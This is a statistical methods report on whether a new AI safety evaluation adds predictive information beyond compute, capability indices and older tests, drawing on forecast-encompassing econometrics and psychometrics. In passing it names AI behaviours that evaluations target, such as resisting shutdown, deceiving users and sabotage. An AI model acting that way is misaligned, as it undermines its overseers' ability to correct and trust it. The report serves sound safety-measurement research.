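# Testing whether a new safety evaluation adds information beyond existing ones

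## What it means for a safety evaluation to add information

A safety evaluation is a test that developers, government institutes or outside researchers run on an AI model to learn whether it could cause serious harm. It adds information when its result improves predictions of the model's later behaviour beyond what evidence that is easier to obtain allows. This evidence includes the computing power used in training, scores on general benchmarks, older safety tests and the record of the previous model. Psychologists began to expect the same of their own tests in the 1950s and call this property incremental validity.

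Suppose a developer has just trained a new model. It knows the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), the model's score on a general capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and its results on three older safety tests, two of them on hacking. An outside group offers a fourth test, also on hacking, that would take two weeks to run. The group can show that repeated runs give similar scores, that scores differ between models, and that security experts find the tasks realistic. This evidence doesn't show whether the developer would learn anything new from the test. To find out, the developer needs a set of earlier models with scores on all four tests and a record of their later behaviour. It can then check whether forecasts of that behaviour are more accurate with the fourth score than without it.

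In its 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. If the only question were which model is better at hacking, one of these tests would probably have answered it. The others are worth running only if they help answer a further question, such as which kinds of attack the model can carry out. Anthropic also has a general measure to compare such tests against. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) mentions an internal version of a public capability index.

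### Two kinds of evaluation, and their cheaper rivals

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) divides safety evaluations into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer systems or acquiring a weapon. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it resists being shut down or gives in to malicious users. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the difference as one between capability, which is what a model can do when testers push it to its limit, and propensity, which is what it does by default. Developers report both kinds of evaluation together, as Anthropic did in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

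The best existing predictor of a score plausibly differs between the two kinds of evaluation. Hacking draws on programming and reasoning, so a general capability index may already predict much of a hacking score. Whether a model deceives its users depends more on how its developer trained it, so the previous model's record may predict a deception score better than the index does.

This report calls all such easier-to-obtain evidence "baseline signals". The best-known general capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. The benchmarks can be compared because some models have been tested on several of them, and a model scores higher for doing well on the harder ones. The index gives each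 model a single public score, which makes it a demanding baseline for any new test.

The outcome, which psychologists call the criterion, is the later or independent behaviour that an evaluation is supposed to predict. It might be the rate of harmful answers in ordinary use, or how far a novice gets with a dangerous task when the model helps. It has to be measured independently of the test. If teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing their test scores, the ratings will agree with the scores whether or not the test measures intelligence. An expert panel that rates a model's risk after reading the test report would make the same mistake.

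Correlation measures how closely two quantities go together across a set of models. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Many AI studies use a version that compares only the order in which two tests rank the models. Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the outcome across models that a straight-line prediction from the test accounts for. A correlation of 0.5 means that share is only 25%.

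### Sechrest's demand

*The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) credits the psychologist Lee Sechrest with first proposing incremental validity, in 1963. Sechrest argued that a test for practical use must improve not only on chance but also on predictions from data that practitioners already collect easily and routinely. At a minimum, these data include a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. The test should also improve on simpler and less expensive tests. For an AI model, the developer, release date and training compute correspond to the biographical facts, and older safety evaluations correspond to the less expensive tests.

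Hunsley and Meyer give an example in which a test that predicts well on its own adds much less to an existing test. Test A explains 15% of the variance in an outcome, test B explains 20%, and together they explain 24%. Although B is the better predictor, it adds only nine percentage points for someone who already has A, because the other 11 of its 20 points, or 55%, duplicate what A explains.

A new measure can improve prediction a lot or not at all. General mental ability tests correlate at 0.51 with job performance, and adding work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, raises the combined correlation to 0.63. This increases the share of variance explained from about 26% to about 40%. In contrast, a 1984 review of clinical assessment found that judges who received videotapes of interviews did no better than judges who had only the transcripts. The tapes contained plenty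 of information, but none beyond the transcripts that improved the judges' predictions.

### Four claims that people run together

People may argue for a new evaluation by claiming that it is reliable, measures something distinct, predicts an outcome, or predicts that outcome better than existing evidence does. Only the last of these claims is about incremental validity.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random measurement error. A score needs some reliability to predict an outcome, but reliability doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, the number of letters in a model's name can be measured with perfect reliability, but there is no reason to expect it to predict sabotage. Safety scores can also be unreliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well a model's standing on a combined safety score would hold up if the benchmark changed, or if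 the scaffold did (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). The estimate, based on five models, was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be nearly worthless or very good. If the true reliability were 0.25, standard test theory would cap the score's correlation with any outcome at 0.5.

A more reliable test can also be mistaken for one that measures something new. Suppose the fourth hacking test is in effect the second one with ten times as many tasks. It may improve forecasts simply because it is less noisy. A developer who only wants better forecasts should welcome that, though running more of the old test might be cheaper. But the improvement doesn't support a researcher's claim that the test has uncovered a separate danger.

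Claims that a safety evaluation measures something distinct usually rest on its low correlations with other measures, such as capability, but noise also produces low correlations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks rank twelve models and found agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than random orderings would give. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the benchmarks, AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, and the safest on a third, AgentDojo. The paper treats this as consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent dimensions of safety, but the agreement figure alone is just as consistent with rankings that are mostly noise.

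A test's label does not establish what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the question is not answerable. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The study also found that safety tests with the same label often agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the tests are badly constructed, since a concept such as refusal may have several parts.

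A test may also predict harm only because it tracks training compute. Suppose that across a set of models, compute correlates at 0.75 with some later measure of misuse, and the new test correlates at 0.80 with compute and 0.60 with misuse. Alone, the test explains 36% of the variance in misuse, which looks like strong validation. But 0.80 times 0.75 is 0.60, the correlation expected if the test were a noisy measure of compute with no other connection to misuse. If the developer already knows each model's compute, adding the test doesn't improve a linear forecast of misuse.

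A test can be reliable, partly distinct and predictive, and still add no information. For example, a score might reflect both a model's reasoning skill and how it formats its answers. The score correlates with the outcome because of reasoning skill, which the capability index already captures. Formatting makes the score differ from that index but doesn't help predict the outcome. A test is guaranteed to improve the forecast only if it correlates with the outcome and is completely uncorrelated with the baseline signals.

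### Added to what, for predicting what, among which models

How much information a test adds depends on the baseline, meaning what the evaluator already knows. In the example of tests A and B, B adds 20 points for someone who starts with nothing and nine for someone who has A. Likewise, a new hacking test might add a good deal for someone who knows only a model's release date, and almost nothing for someone who has its results on three older hacking tests. The baseline also changes over time, because a test that becomes routine is part of the baseline for the next one.

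Whether a new evaluation adds information also depends on the outcome being predicted. A 1996 study by Scott Lilienfeld compared two questionnaire scales for antisocial personality. The newer scale added information to the older one for most of the outcomes he used, and the older added information to the newer for several others. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports the same dependence for the AgentHarm safety score. With general capability held constant, the score's correlation with three different outcomes was −0.23, +0.13 and +0.72, though the analysis covered only 19 models.

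How much a safety evaluation adds depends on which models are tested. Across a range from small open models to the largest commercial ones, capability varies so much that it may hide whatever else a test measures. Capability varies much less among a handful of leading models from the same half-year, so an alignment test might add more there, or it might fail to distinguish the models because they all score near the ceiling. The amount added also depends on how common the predicted outcome is. Psychologists have long warned that even a valid test tends to add little when predicting very rare events.

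A result therefore applies first to the model panel, the set of models on which researchers have run all the measures being compared. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that extending a benchmark result to tasks and conditions outside the original sample requires evidence, and that adding more subject areas to the benchmark does not provide that evidence. Successful prediction on independently built systems, or on later models that researchers had kept out of the analysis, would be better evidence. A complete claim for the fourth hacking test might be that, for commercial models released in 2025 and 2026, adding its score to compute, the capability index and the three older tests improves forecasts of successful misuse in the first three months after release.

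### How weakly benchmarks connect to harm

Few safety benchmarks come close to supporting such a claim, because most have no firm link to any outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, looked for the causes in the design of 210 benchmarks, using a definition of safety broad enough to include bias and privacy. They found that 81% test only risks their makers specified in advance, and that 68% rely on single exchanges with a model, unlike much real use. Only 38% explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

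Benchmark scores can mean different things even when the benchmarks take their harm categories from the same sources. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers, and used each benchmark's scoring method to grade the same answers from 13 models. On one set of prompts, the share of answers graded unsafe ranged from about 12% under the strictest definition of harm to 97% under the loosest. A scoring method that marks nearly every answer unsafe gives all models nearly the same score, which leaves little variation to correlate with an outcome.

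Safety benchmarks also rarely measure how severe a harm is. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues, 79% reduce safety mainly or wholly to a pass rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades. Halving a toxicity score may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, since nobody has established how the scale relates to exposure. The counts come from hand coding, and Yu and colleagues present them as indicative. Their review covers how people build benchmarks, but not whether a score predicts harm better than compute does.

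Yu and colleagues also show how much a pass rate can leave out. They estimated exposure by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of harmful request by how often that type appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 95% of test requests for hateful content and 81% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about four times as high for sexual content. Sexual requests are also far more common in WildChat, so the estimated exposure was about 160 times as high, at roughly one in 90 queries compared with seven in 100,000 for hateful content.

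## Forecast encompassing and horse-race regressions

Economists had the same problem with forecasts of the national economy. A firm that already subscribed to one forecast of next quarter's growth had reason to pay for another only if the two together would predict better than the first alone. The statistical tests economists developed for this problem also apply to safety evaluations. The developer makes two forecasts of each AI model's later behaviour: a baseline forecast from compute, the capability index and older tests, and a new forecast from the evaluation on offer. Under the definition in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing* (Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, 1998), the baseline forecast encompasses the new one if the best weighted average of the two puts all its weight on the baseline. In that case, the new evaluation adds no information about that behaviour.

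### Three regressions

Let y be the outcome, f₁ the baseline forecast and f₂ the new forecast. Their errors are e₁ = y − f₁ and e₂ = y − f₂. A regression finds the weights on a set of predictors that bring their sum closest to the outcome, counting distance in squared errors. The most general test regresses the outcome on both forecasts:

y = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + u

Here α is a constant and u is what the forecasts leave unexplained. This is called a horse-race regression because the predictors compete to explain the same outcome. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, used it to compare forecasts of economic growth. If β₂ is zero and β₁ is not, the baseline forecast encompasses the new one. If both weights differ from zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks. If both are zero, neither forecast improves on predicting the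 average. Some economists force the weights to sum to one, but Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, objected that this prevents two worthless forecasts from both getting a weight of zero, as they should.

Chong and Hendry's test, from 1986, looks at the baseline forecast's mistakes:

e₁ = α + θf₂ + u

A forecast's error is the part of the outcome it did not predict, as The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains. If the new forecast predicts some of the baseline's error, θ differs from zero and the new forecast adds information. This test is the horse-race regression with β₁ fixed at 1, so it uses the baseline forecast without rescaling it.

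The test of Harvey and his co-authors comes from asking how best to average the two forecasts. Give the new forecast a weight of λ and the baseline forecast the rest:

f_c = (1 − λ)f₁ + λf₂

Subtracting both sides from y gives the error of the combined forecast, e_c = (1 − λ)e₁ + λe₂. Rearranging this gives

e₁ = λ(e₁ − e₂) + e_c

which is a regression of the baseline forecast's error on the difference between the two errors. Least squares chooses the λ that makes the leftover term e_c as small as possible, and e_c is the combined forecast's error. The estimated slope is therefore also the best weight for the new forecast. A λ of 0 means that the baseline forecast encompasses the new one, and a λ of 1 means the reverse. Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, sets out the same steps.

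If the errors average zero, the best weight is

λ = (σ₁² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two errors and σ₁₂ is their covariance, a measure of how far they move together. The numerator is the average of e₁(e₁ − e₂), so the test comes down to whether that average is zero.

The three regressions can give different results, as Clements and Harvey (2006) show in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, although economists often treat them as interchangeable. They agree when the baseline forecast has the right scale, so that the outcome rises by one unit on average for each unit rise in f₁. Suppose the baseline forecast varies too little, predicting misuse rates between 2% and 3% for models whose true rates run from 1% to 4%. It will be too low for the worst models and too high for the best, and any new score that correlates with it will also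 correlate with those errors. Chong and Hendry's test will then indicate that the new score adds information, even though rescaling the baseline forecast would have fixed the errors. The horse-race regression avoids this problem because β₁ rescales the baseline forecast.

In simulations with badly scaled forecasts, Clements and Harvey found cases where β₂ was exactly zero but both restricted regressions gave the new forecast a nonzero weight. Even when the forecasts were well scaled, the horse-race regression was usually better at detecting real information. The horse-race regression is therefore the safer default for AI evaluations, whose scores are rarely on the same scale as the outcome.

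### What Fair and Shiller found

Fair and Shiller's 1988 paper compared six sets of forecasts of real gross national product in the United States, using 40 forecasts made one quarter ahead and 37 made four quarters ahead. Three sets were made at the time and came from a survey of professional forecasters and two companies, DRI and WEFA. Fair and Shiller produced the other three afterwards by running statistical models on only the data from before each forecast. One was Fair's own 133-equation model of the economy, another predicted seven economic series from their past values, and the third predicted 17 components of national product and added them up.

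DRI's and WEFA's forecasts were so similar that neither had a statistically significant weight in a regression that included both, although each had a significant weight alongside the two simpler statistical models. Two near-identical safety tests could likewise each look useless in a regression that included both, even if dropping both would make predictions much worse. An evaluator should therefore also test the two weights jointly.

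The survey did best at one quarter ahead, but its respondents answered later in the quarter than the companies did, so they had seen more data. An evaluation of a finished AI model would have a similar advantage over older tests run on an unfinished version.

Results also depended on the forecast horizon. At one quarter, Fair's model and the two companies' forecasts each had information that the other lacked. At four quarters, Fair's model still added information to the companies' forecasts, but their weights in regressions that included it fell to about a third and were no longer significant at the 5% level. In *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation* (Fair and Shiller, 1987), the models built from past values of several series added information to Fair's model at four quarters but not at one. A safety test could likewise help predict misuse in the first month after release but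 not in the first year, or the reverse.

The oddest result was that DRI and WEFA had significant *negative* weights when paired with the survey for one-quarter-ahead forecasts. Fair and Shiller explain how a good forecast can get a negative weight. In their example, DRI's forecast is X₁, the best forecast from information available early in the quarter. Later information justifies a correction, X₂, but only a third of the survey's respondents use that information, so the survey's average is X₁ + X₂/3. The best possible forecast, X₁ + X₂, is three times the survey forecast minus twice DRI's. DRI's forecast is useful because it helps to isolate the part of the survey that reflects new information.

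The same thing could happen with AI evaluations. If a hacking score partly reflects how neatly a model formats its answers, a separate measure of formatting could get a negative weight in the same regression and still improve the forecast. Economists usually run one-sided encompassing tests, which look only for positive weights. An evaluator who has no reason to rule out a negative weight should use a two-sided test.

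In *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, Fair (2018) later applied the method to a question closer to the one about safety evaluations. He tested whether forecasts from DSGE models, the elaborate models that many central banks use, contain information beyond the past values of the economic series that go into them. For real output they did, and the past values added nothing to the forecasts. For the price level the result was the opposite.

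### Accuracy and added information

The usual way to compare two forecasts is to see which has the smaller errors. Diebold and Mariano's 1995 test averages the difference in squared errors, e₁² − e₂², over all cases and checks whether the result differs from zero by more than chance would explain. This test suits a developer choosing between two evaluations, but not one deciding whether to add a second evaluation to the one they already have.

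If two forecasts are equally accurate, σ₁² equals σ₂² and the formula gives λ = ½, whatever the correlation between their errors, unless the errors are identical. The two forecasts therefore deserve equal weight, and averaging them reduces the error. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average has a squared error 25% below that of either forecast. So a new evaluation that only matches the accuracy of an existing one still adds information, unless the two make identical errors.

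A clearly worse forecast can help too. Suppose the new forecast's typical error is 25% larger than the baseline's and the errors again correlate at 0.5. The best weight for the new forecast is then 0.29, and the combination reduces the squared error by about 11%. The weight falls to zero only when the errors correlate at 0.8, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. At that point, the new forecast's errors equal the baseline's errors plus unrelated noise.

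Fair also argues, in the published version of his paper, *Information content of DSGE forecasts*, that a forecast with larger errors may contain useful independent information that comparing error sizes cannot reveal. Ericsson (1991), in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance*, argues that a low mean squared error is necessary for a good forecasting model but not sufficient, since a rival model may still explain part of what the model misses.

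### Variance explained and partial correlation

Psychologists run the same test by measuring the gain in variance explained, as in Hunsley and Meyer's example of two overlapping tests. With one baseline measure, that gain depends on three correlations: r_y between the new test and the outcome, r_b between the baseline and the outcome, and r_t between the new test and the baseline.

gain = (r_y − r_b r_t)² / (1 − r_t²)

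Only the excess over the product r_b r_t counts as new information, for the same reason that the hacking test in the earlier example added nothing beyond training compute.

The partial correlation uses the same excess. Remove from the new test everything that the baseline predicts, do the same for the outcome, and correlate what remains:

partial correlation = (r_y − r_b r_t) / √((1 − r_b²)(1 − r_t²))

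Clements and Harvey calculate their horse-race test from the same two sets of residuals. In a linear analysis, a partial correlation of zero, a gain of zero and a β₂ of zero are therefore equivalent.

Suppose a capability index correlates at 0.6 with later misuse, so it explains 36% of the variance in misuse. A developer can run only one more evaluation. Test A is a hacking test that correlates at 0.5 with misuse and 0.8 with the index. Test B is a deception test that correlates at 0.3 with misuse and not at all with the index.

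| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with misuse | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the index | 0.8 | 0 |
| Variance explained alone | 25% | 9% |
| Partial correlation, given the index | 0.04 | 0.375 |
| Variance explained with the index | 36.1% | 45% |
| Gain over the index alone | 0.1 points | 9 points |

Test B adds about 80 times as much explained variance to the index as Test A does, although Test A looks much better in isolation. Test A correlates at 0.8 with the index, and that overlap alone would give it a correlation of 0.48 with misuse. Its actual correlation is 0.50, and the excess of 0.02 gives a gain of 0.0004/0.36, or about 0.1 percentage points. Test B doesn't overlap with the index, so it adds its full 9 points.

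The example also shows that forcing the weights to sum to one can understate how much a new test adds. If the index and Test B are each converted into a forecast of misuse on the right scale, the best prediction adds their deviations from the average, because the two are unrelated. The horse-race regression therefore gives each forecast a weight of 1. A weighted average can't do this, and its best weight on Test B, λ = 0.2, raises the variance explained by only 1.8 points instead of 9. The regression on the difference between errors would correctly find that the index doesn't encompass Test B, but an evaluator who took the 1.8 points as the test's value would understate it by a factor of five.

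### When one forecasting model contains the other

In practice, a developer would probably add the new evaluation's score to the forecasting model it already uses and check whether predictions improve, rather than build a separate forecast from the new evaluation. The two models are then nested, meaning that the larger one contains everything in the smaller one. Comparing their accuracy on new cases is biased against the added score.

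Clark and West (2006) explain the bias in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*. Suppose the new score is unrelated to the outcome, so its true weight is zero. With limited data, its estimated weight will be slightly above or below zero, which adds noise to every forecast the larger model makes. A worthless score should therefore make forecasts a little worse, so if the two models do equally well, the new score has done better than a worthless one would.

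The size of the bias follows from a line of algebra. Let f₁ now be the smaller model's forecast and f₂ the larger model's. Since e₂ = e₁ − (f₂ − f₁), squaring and rearranging gives

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(f₂ − f₁) − (f₂ − f₁)²

If the new score adds no information, the first term on the right averages about zero, but the squared term still counts against the larger model. Clark and West therefore add the average of the squared term back before comparing the models. If the smaller model's mean squared error is 1.00, the larger model's is 1.01, and the squared difference between their forecasts averages 0.04, the raw comparison favours the smaller model by 0.01, but the corrected comparison favours the larger by 0.03. The correction leaves the average of 2e₁(f₂ − f₁). Because f₂ − f₁ equals e₁ − e₂, this is twice the quantity that Harvey et al. test, so the corrected accuracy comparison is an encompassing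 test.

Clark and West checked the correction in 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictor was worthless. Both tests were set to a false alarm rate of 10%. The median actual rate was about 8% with the correction and below 1% without it. Because the uncorrected test so rarely detects a gain, it will also miss many real ones.

In *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, Clark and McCracken (1999) give a case where the choice of test changed the answer. They forecast changes in American inflation with and without unemployment data, fitting the first models to 115 quarters and making 46 forecasts from 1987 to 1998. All of the encompassing tests showed that unemployment data helped, though one only marginally, while none of the tests of equal accuracy did. They suggest that the accuracy tests may have been too weak to detect the effect.

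Their simulations also show that an incomplete baseline can make a useless variable look informative. In one set, the outcome depended on its own values in the two previous periods. The new variable had no effect on the outcome but was correlated with the older of those two values. An automatic rule for choosing the baseline often left that older value out, and the new variable then stood in for it. As a result, an encompassing test set to a 10% false-alarm rate wrongly indicated that the new variable was informative in 34% of runs. Similarly, a safety evaluation could appear to add information when it doesn't if the analyst left an informative older test out of the baseline.

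In nested comparisons, if the new score adds no information, the two models' forecasts become identical as data accumulate, so both the difference in their errors and the variance of that difference shrink towards zero. The ordinary test statistic, which divides the difference by the square root of its variance, then no longer follows a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken tabulated critical values for this case. Clark and West argue that normal critical values are close enough for their corrected test, and Pitarakis has since designed an encompassing test whose large-sample distribution is exactly normal.

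A significant result from the corrected test doesn't mean that the developer should use the new score. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish between whether a predictor would help if its weight were known exactly and whether it helps when forecasters must estimate the weight from their data. The Clark–West correction addresses the first question. A score may be related to misuse, yet a developer with 25 past models may estimate its weight so badly that forecasts get worse. For a decision about the next model, the relevant figure is the uncorrected error on new cases. The corrected test is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the evaluation has found something worth measuring on more models.

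### Rare yes-or-no outcomes

Many of the outcomes that safety evaluations are meant to predict either happen or don't. A forecast is then a probability f, and the outcome Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error (f − Y)² still works as a score, under the name of Brier score. The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

−Y ln f − (1 − Y) ln(1 − f)

Lower is better on both scores. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the other does.

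The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal when events are rare. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, and that one forecaster gives the correct rate while another gives one in 100,000. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse, because both forecasts and nearly all the outcomes are close to zero. The expected logarithmic score is 46% worse. A developer who judged evaluations by squared error could therefore conclude that a test adds nothing, even though it distinguishes a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. Such differences matter when OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour in production traffic.

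Clements and Harvey found that, with unlimited data, the two scores give the same answer about whether one forecast encompasses another. In a finite sample, combining forecasts may significantly improve one score but not the other. In simulations with sample sizes starting at 25 forecasts, their test based on the logarithmic score also gave too many false positives when there were few forecasts.

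The horse-race regression needs a new form as well, since a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by predicting the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × baseline + β₂ × new score

The analyst fits the equation with and without the new score and compares the fits with a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic is twice the number of cases multiplied by the fall in the average logarithmic score when the new score is added. If the new score adds no information, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples. With 40 AI models and a fall from 0.50 to 0.46, the statistic is 2 × 40 × 0.04 = 3.2, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. The 3.84 threshold is unreliable when there are few events.

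The logarithmic score is infinite if a forecaster assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Passing all 500 runs of a test does not show that a model's failure rate is zero, since a model with a true rate of one in 500 would pass them all more than a third of the time. The analyst should convert such a result into a small positive probability of failure before scoring it. Large volumes of traffic also do not make up for a small number of models. A million conversations from 20 models can estimate each model's failure rate very precisely, but they provide only 20 cases for testing whether a higher test score goes with a higher failure rate.

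### From quarters to AI models

Economists' forecasts are ordered in time, one per quarter, and use the same units as the outcome. A panel of AI models has neither property, so forecast encompassing tests need several changes before they can be applied to such a panel.

A refusal rate or a score out of 100 has to be converted into a predicted outcome before it can serve as a forecast. The analyst estimates this conversion from models whose later behaviour is known, and might find, for example, that each extra ten points on a hacking test was associated with 0.2 more successful misuse cases per million users. The two regressions on forecast errors require the conversion, because subtracting a hacking score from a misuse rate is meaningless. The horse-race regression can use raw scores because it estimates the scale itself.

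The AI models used to fit the forecasts must not be the ones used to test them. Fair and Shiller insisted on the same separation for economic forecasts, citing the extreme case of a model with as many adjustable parameters as observations. Such a model would fit the past perfectly and win any horse race on that data, however badly it predicted new data. For AI models, the closest equivalent is to fit the forecasts on older models and test them on newer ones. If there are too few models for that, the analyst can leave out one developer at a time, fit both the baseline forecast and the enlarged one on the other developers' models, and predict the models left out.

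Leaving out single models is riskier, even apart from the similarity between models from the same developer. A forecast that uses no information about the left-out model might always predict the average misuse rate of the other models. When the left-out model has a high misuse rate, the average of the others is a little lower, so these forecasts have a correlation of exactly −1 with the outcome. A horse-race regression on leave-one-out forecasts can therefore give a large weight to an uninformative one. Comparing the held-out errors directly avoids this problem.

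Permutation can replace the tables of critical values, which economists derived for data that arrive in sequence. The analyst fits the baseline forecast and records its error for each AI model, then shuffles these errors among the models and adds them back to the baseline forecasts. This creates artificial outcomes that the new score can predict better than the baseline only by luck. After a few thousand shuffles, the analyst can see how often luck produces a gain as large as the real one. Shuffling the new scores instead would be simpler, but it would destroy their correlation with the baseline, so the artificial data would no longer resemble the real data. Clark and McCracken describe a similar method for economic data, which keeps the predictors fixed and builds artificial outcomes from the smaller forecasting model's predictions plus randomised errors.

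Errors are likely to be similar across a developer's models, because the models share data, training methods and safeguards. Fair and Shiller had a similar problem with forecasts made four quarters ahead, whose periods overlap, and widened their margins of error to allow for it. Their correction relies on the order of the quarters, but AI models have no single order. The analyst can instead shuffle errors only among models from the same developer, and estimate the margin of error by resampling whole developers. For each resample, the analyst draws developers at random, with repeats allowed, includes all the models from each one drawn, and recalculates the gain. If the gain disappears whenever one developer is missing from the draw, the evidence comes from that developer's models and may not extend to others.

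## How the regression can mislead when the data points are AI models

Shuffling and resampling the data by developer addresses only one source of false confidence. The regressions also assume each baseline signal is measured exactly, but a capability index contains random error, and outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many commercial models. In addition, scores bunch near the top of the scale, analysts try several equations, and the same judge may grade both the new evaluation and the outcome. Any of these problems can make an evaluation that adds no information look useful, and some can hide the value of a good one.

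### Random error in the baseline

Suppose that a single trait, skill at hacking, correlates at 0.6 with later misuse. An old test and a new test both measure that trait and nothing else, each with a reliability of 0.7. Random error lowers each test's correlation with misuse to 0.6 × √0.7, or 0.502, so the old test alone explains 25.2% of the variance. The two tests correlate with each other at 0.7, and together they explain

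R² = (2 × 0.252) / (1 + 0.7) = 29.6%

Adding the new test raises the explained variance in misuse by 4.4 percentage points, to 29.6%, and its partial correlation with misuse is 0.24, although it measures nothing that the old test doesn't. It helps because the two tests make separate random errors, which partly cancel. Doubling the length of the old test would raise its reliability to 0.82 and also explain 29.6% of the variance.

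A researcher with a larger panel is more likely to mistake this gain for evidence of a second danger. The partial correlation would be statistically significant about a third of the time with 40 independent models and about 80% of the time with 131.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales correlate at 0.49 with swimming pool deaths because hot weather increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a significant partial correlation of 0.33. A spurious link remained in 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation.

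They also calculated how often a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would actually give them. With 30 cases and strong correlations, the rate was 7% if both measures had a reliability of 0.8, and 12% if both had a reliability of 0.4. With 30,000 cases, the rates were 25% and 76%, even though the correlations were much weaker. So a panel of 30 AI models is fairly safe from this error, mainly because it can detect so little. The error rate is usually highest when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that, the scores are too noisy for any effect to show.

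Two common arguments for new measures have related flaws. The first is that two tests must measure different things if each has a significant weight in a regression that includes both. If both tests measure one trait that correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, and both have a reliability of 0.8, this argument leads to the wrong conclusion more than 65% of the time with 300 cases. The second, which Westfall and Yarkoni call "mine is better", is that a new test must be superior if its weight is significant and the old test's is not. This pattern can appear in more than half of studies even when the two tests are equally good. An analyst who wants to show that one test is better should test the difference between them directly.

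A latent-variable model addresses the first problem by treating each score as an unobserved trait plus random error, and relating the outcome to the traits. With one baseline measure, the correction to the excess in the earlier gain formula, r_y − r_b r_t, is simple. If the baseline's reliability is ω, the corrected excess is

r_y − r_b r_t / ω

For the two hacking tests, this is 0.502 − (0.502 × 0.7)/0.7, which is zero. The correction also removes Test A's excess of 0.02 in the earlier table if the capability index, which overlapped heavily with that hacking test, has a reliability of 0.96. The deception test, Test B, keeps its whole gain at any reliability because it doesn't overlap with the index.

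Westfall and Yarkoni analysed data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. Psychologists regard extraversion, conscientiousness and openness as the same traits in both questionnaires. Yet in ordinary regressions, the two versions of each trait seemed to contribute separately to predicting many of 60 kinds of behaviour, whereas in latent-variable models they almost never did.

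When a test's reliability is unknown, the analyst can try a range of values and report where the conclusion changes. In the same data, a scale for honesty and humility predicted drug use beyond the other questionnaire only if the scores had a reliability of at least 0.78. The estimated average reliability was 0.74, so the evidence that the scale added information was weak.

A comparison with a longer baseline needs less modelling. The analyst checks whether the old and new tests combined predict better than the old test at double length. If the longer old test predicts equally well, the comparison gives no evidence of a second trait. In the hacking case, once the old test is four times its original length, the new one adds only 0.6 points. The added tasks have to be new ones of the same kind, because repeating the original tasks doesn't reduce error from the choice of tasks.

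### How economists changed their minds about implied volatility

Error in the new measure has the opposite effect and can hide real information. Economists ran into this problem when they compared two forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. Historical volatility is how much prices have moved recently, and implied volatility is how much traders seem to expect them to move, inferred from the price of options (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price). Since traders know the recent past and much else, implied volatility should contain everything useful in historical volatility.

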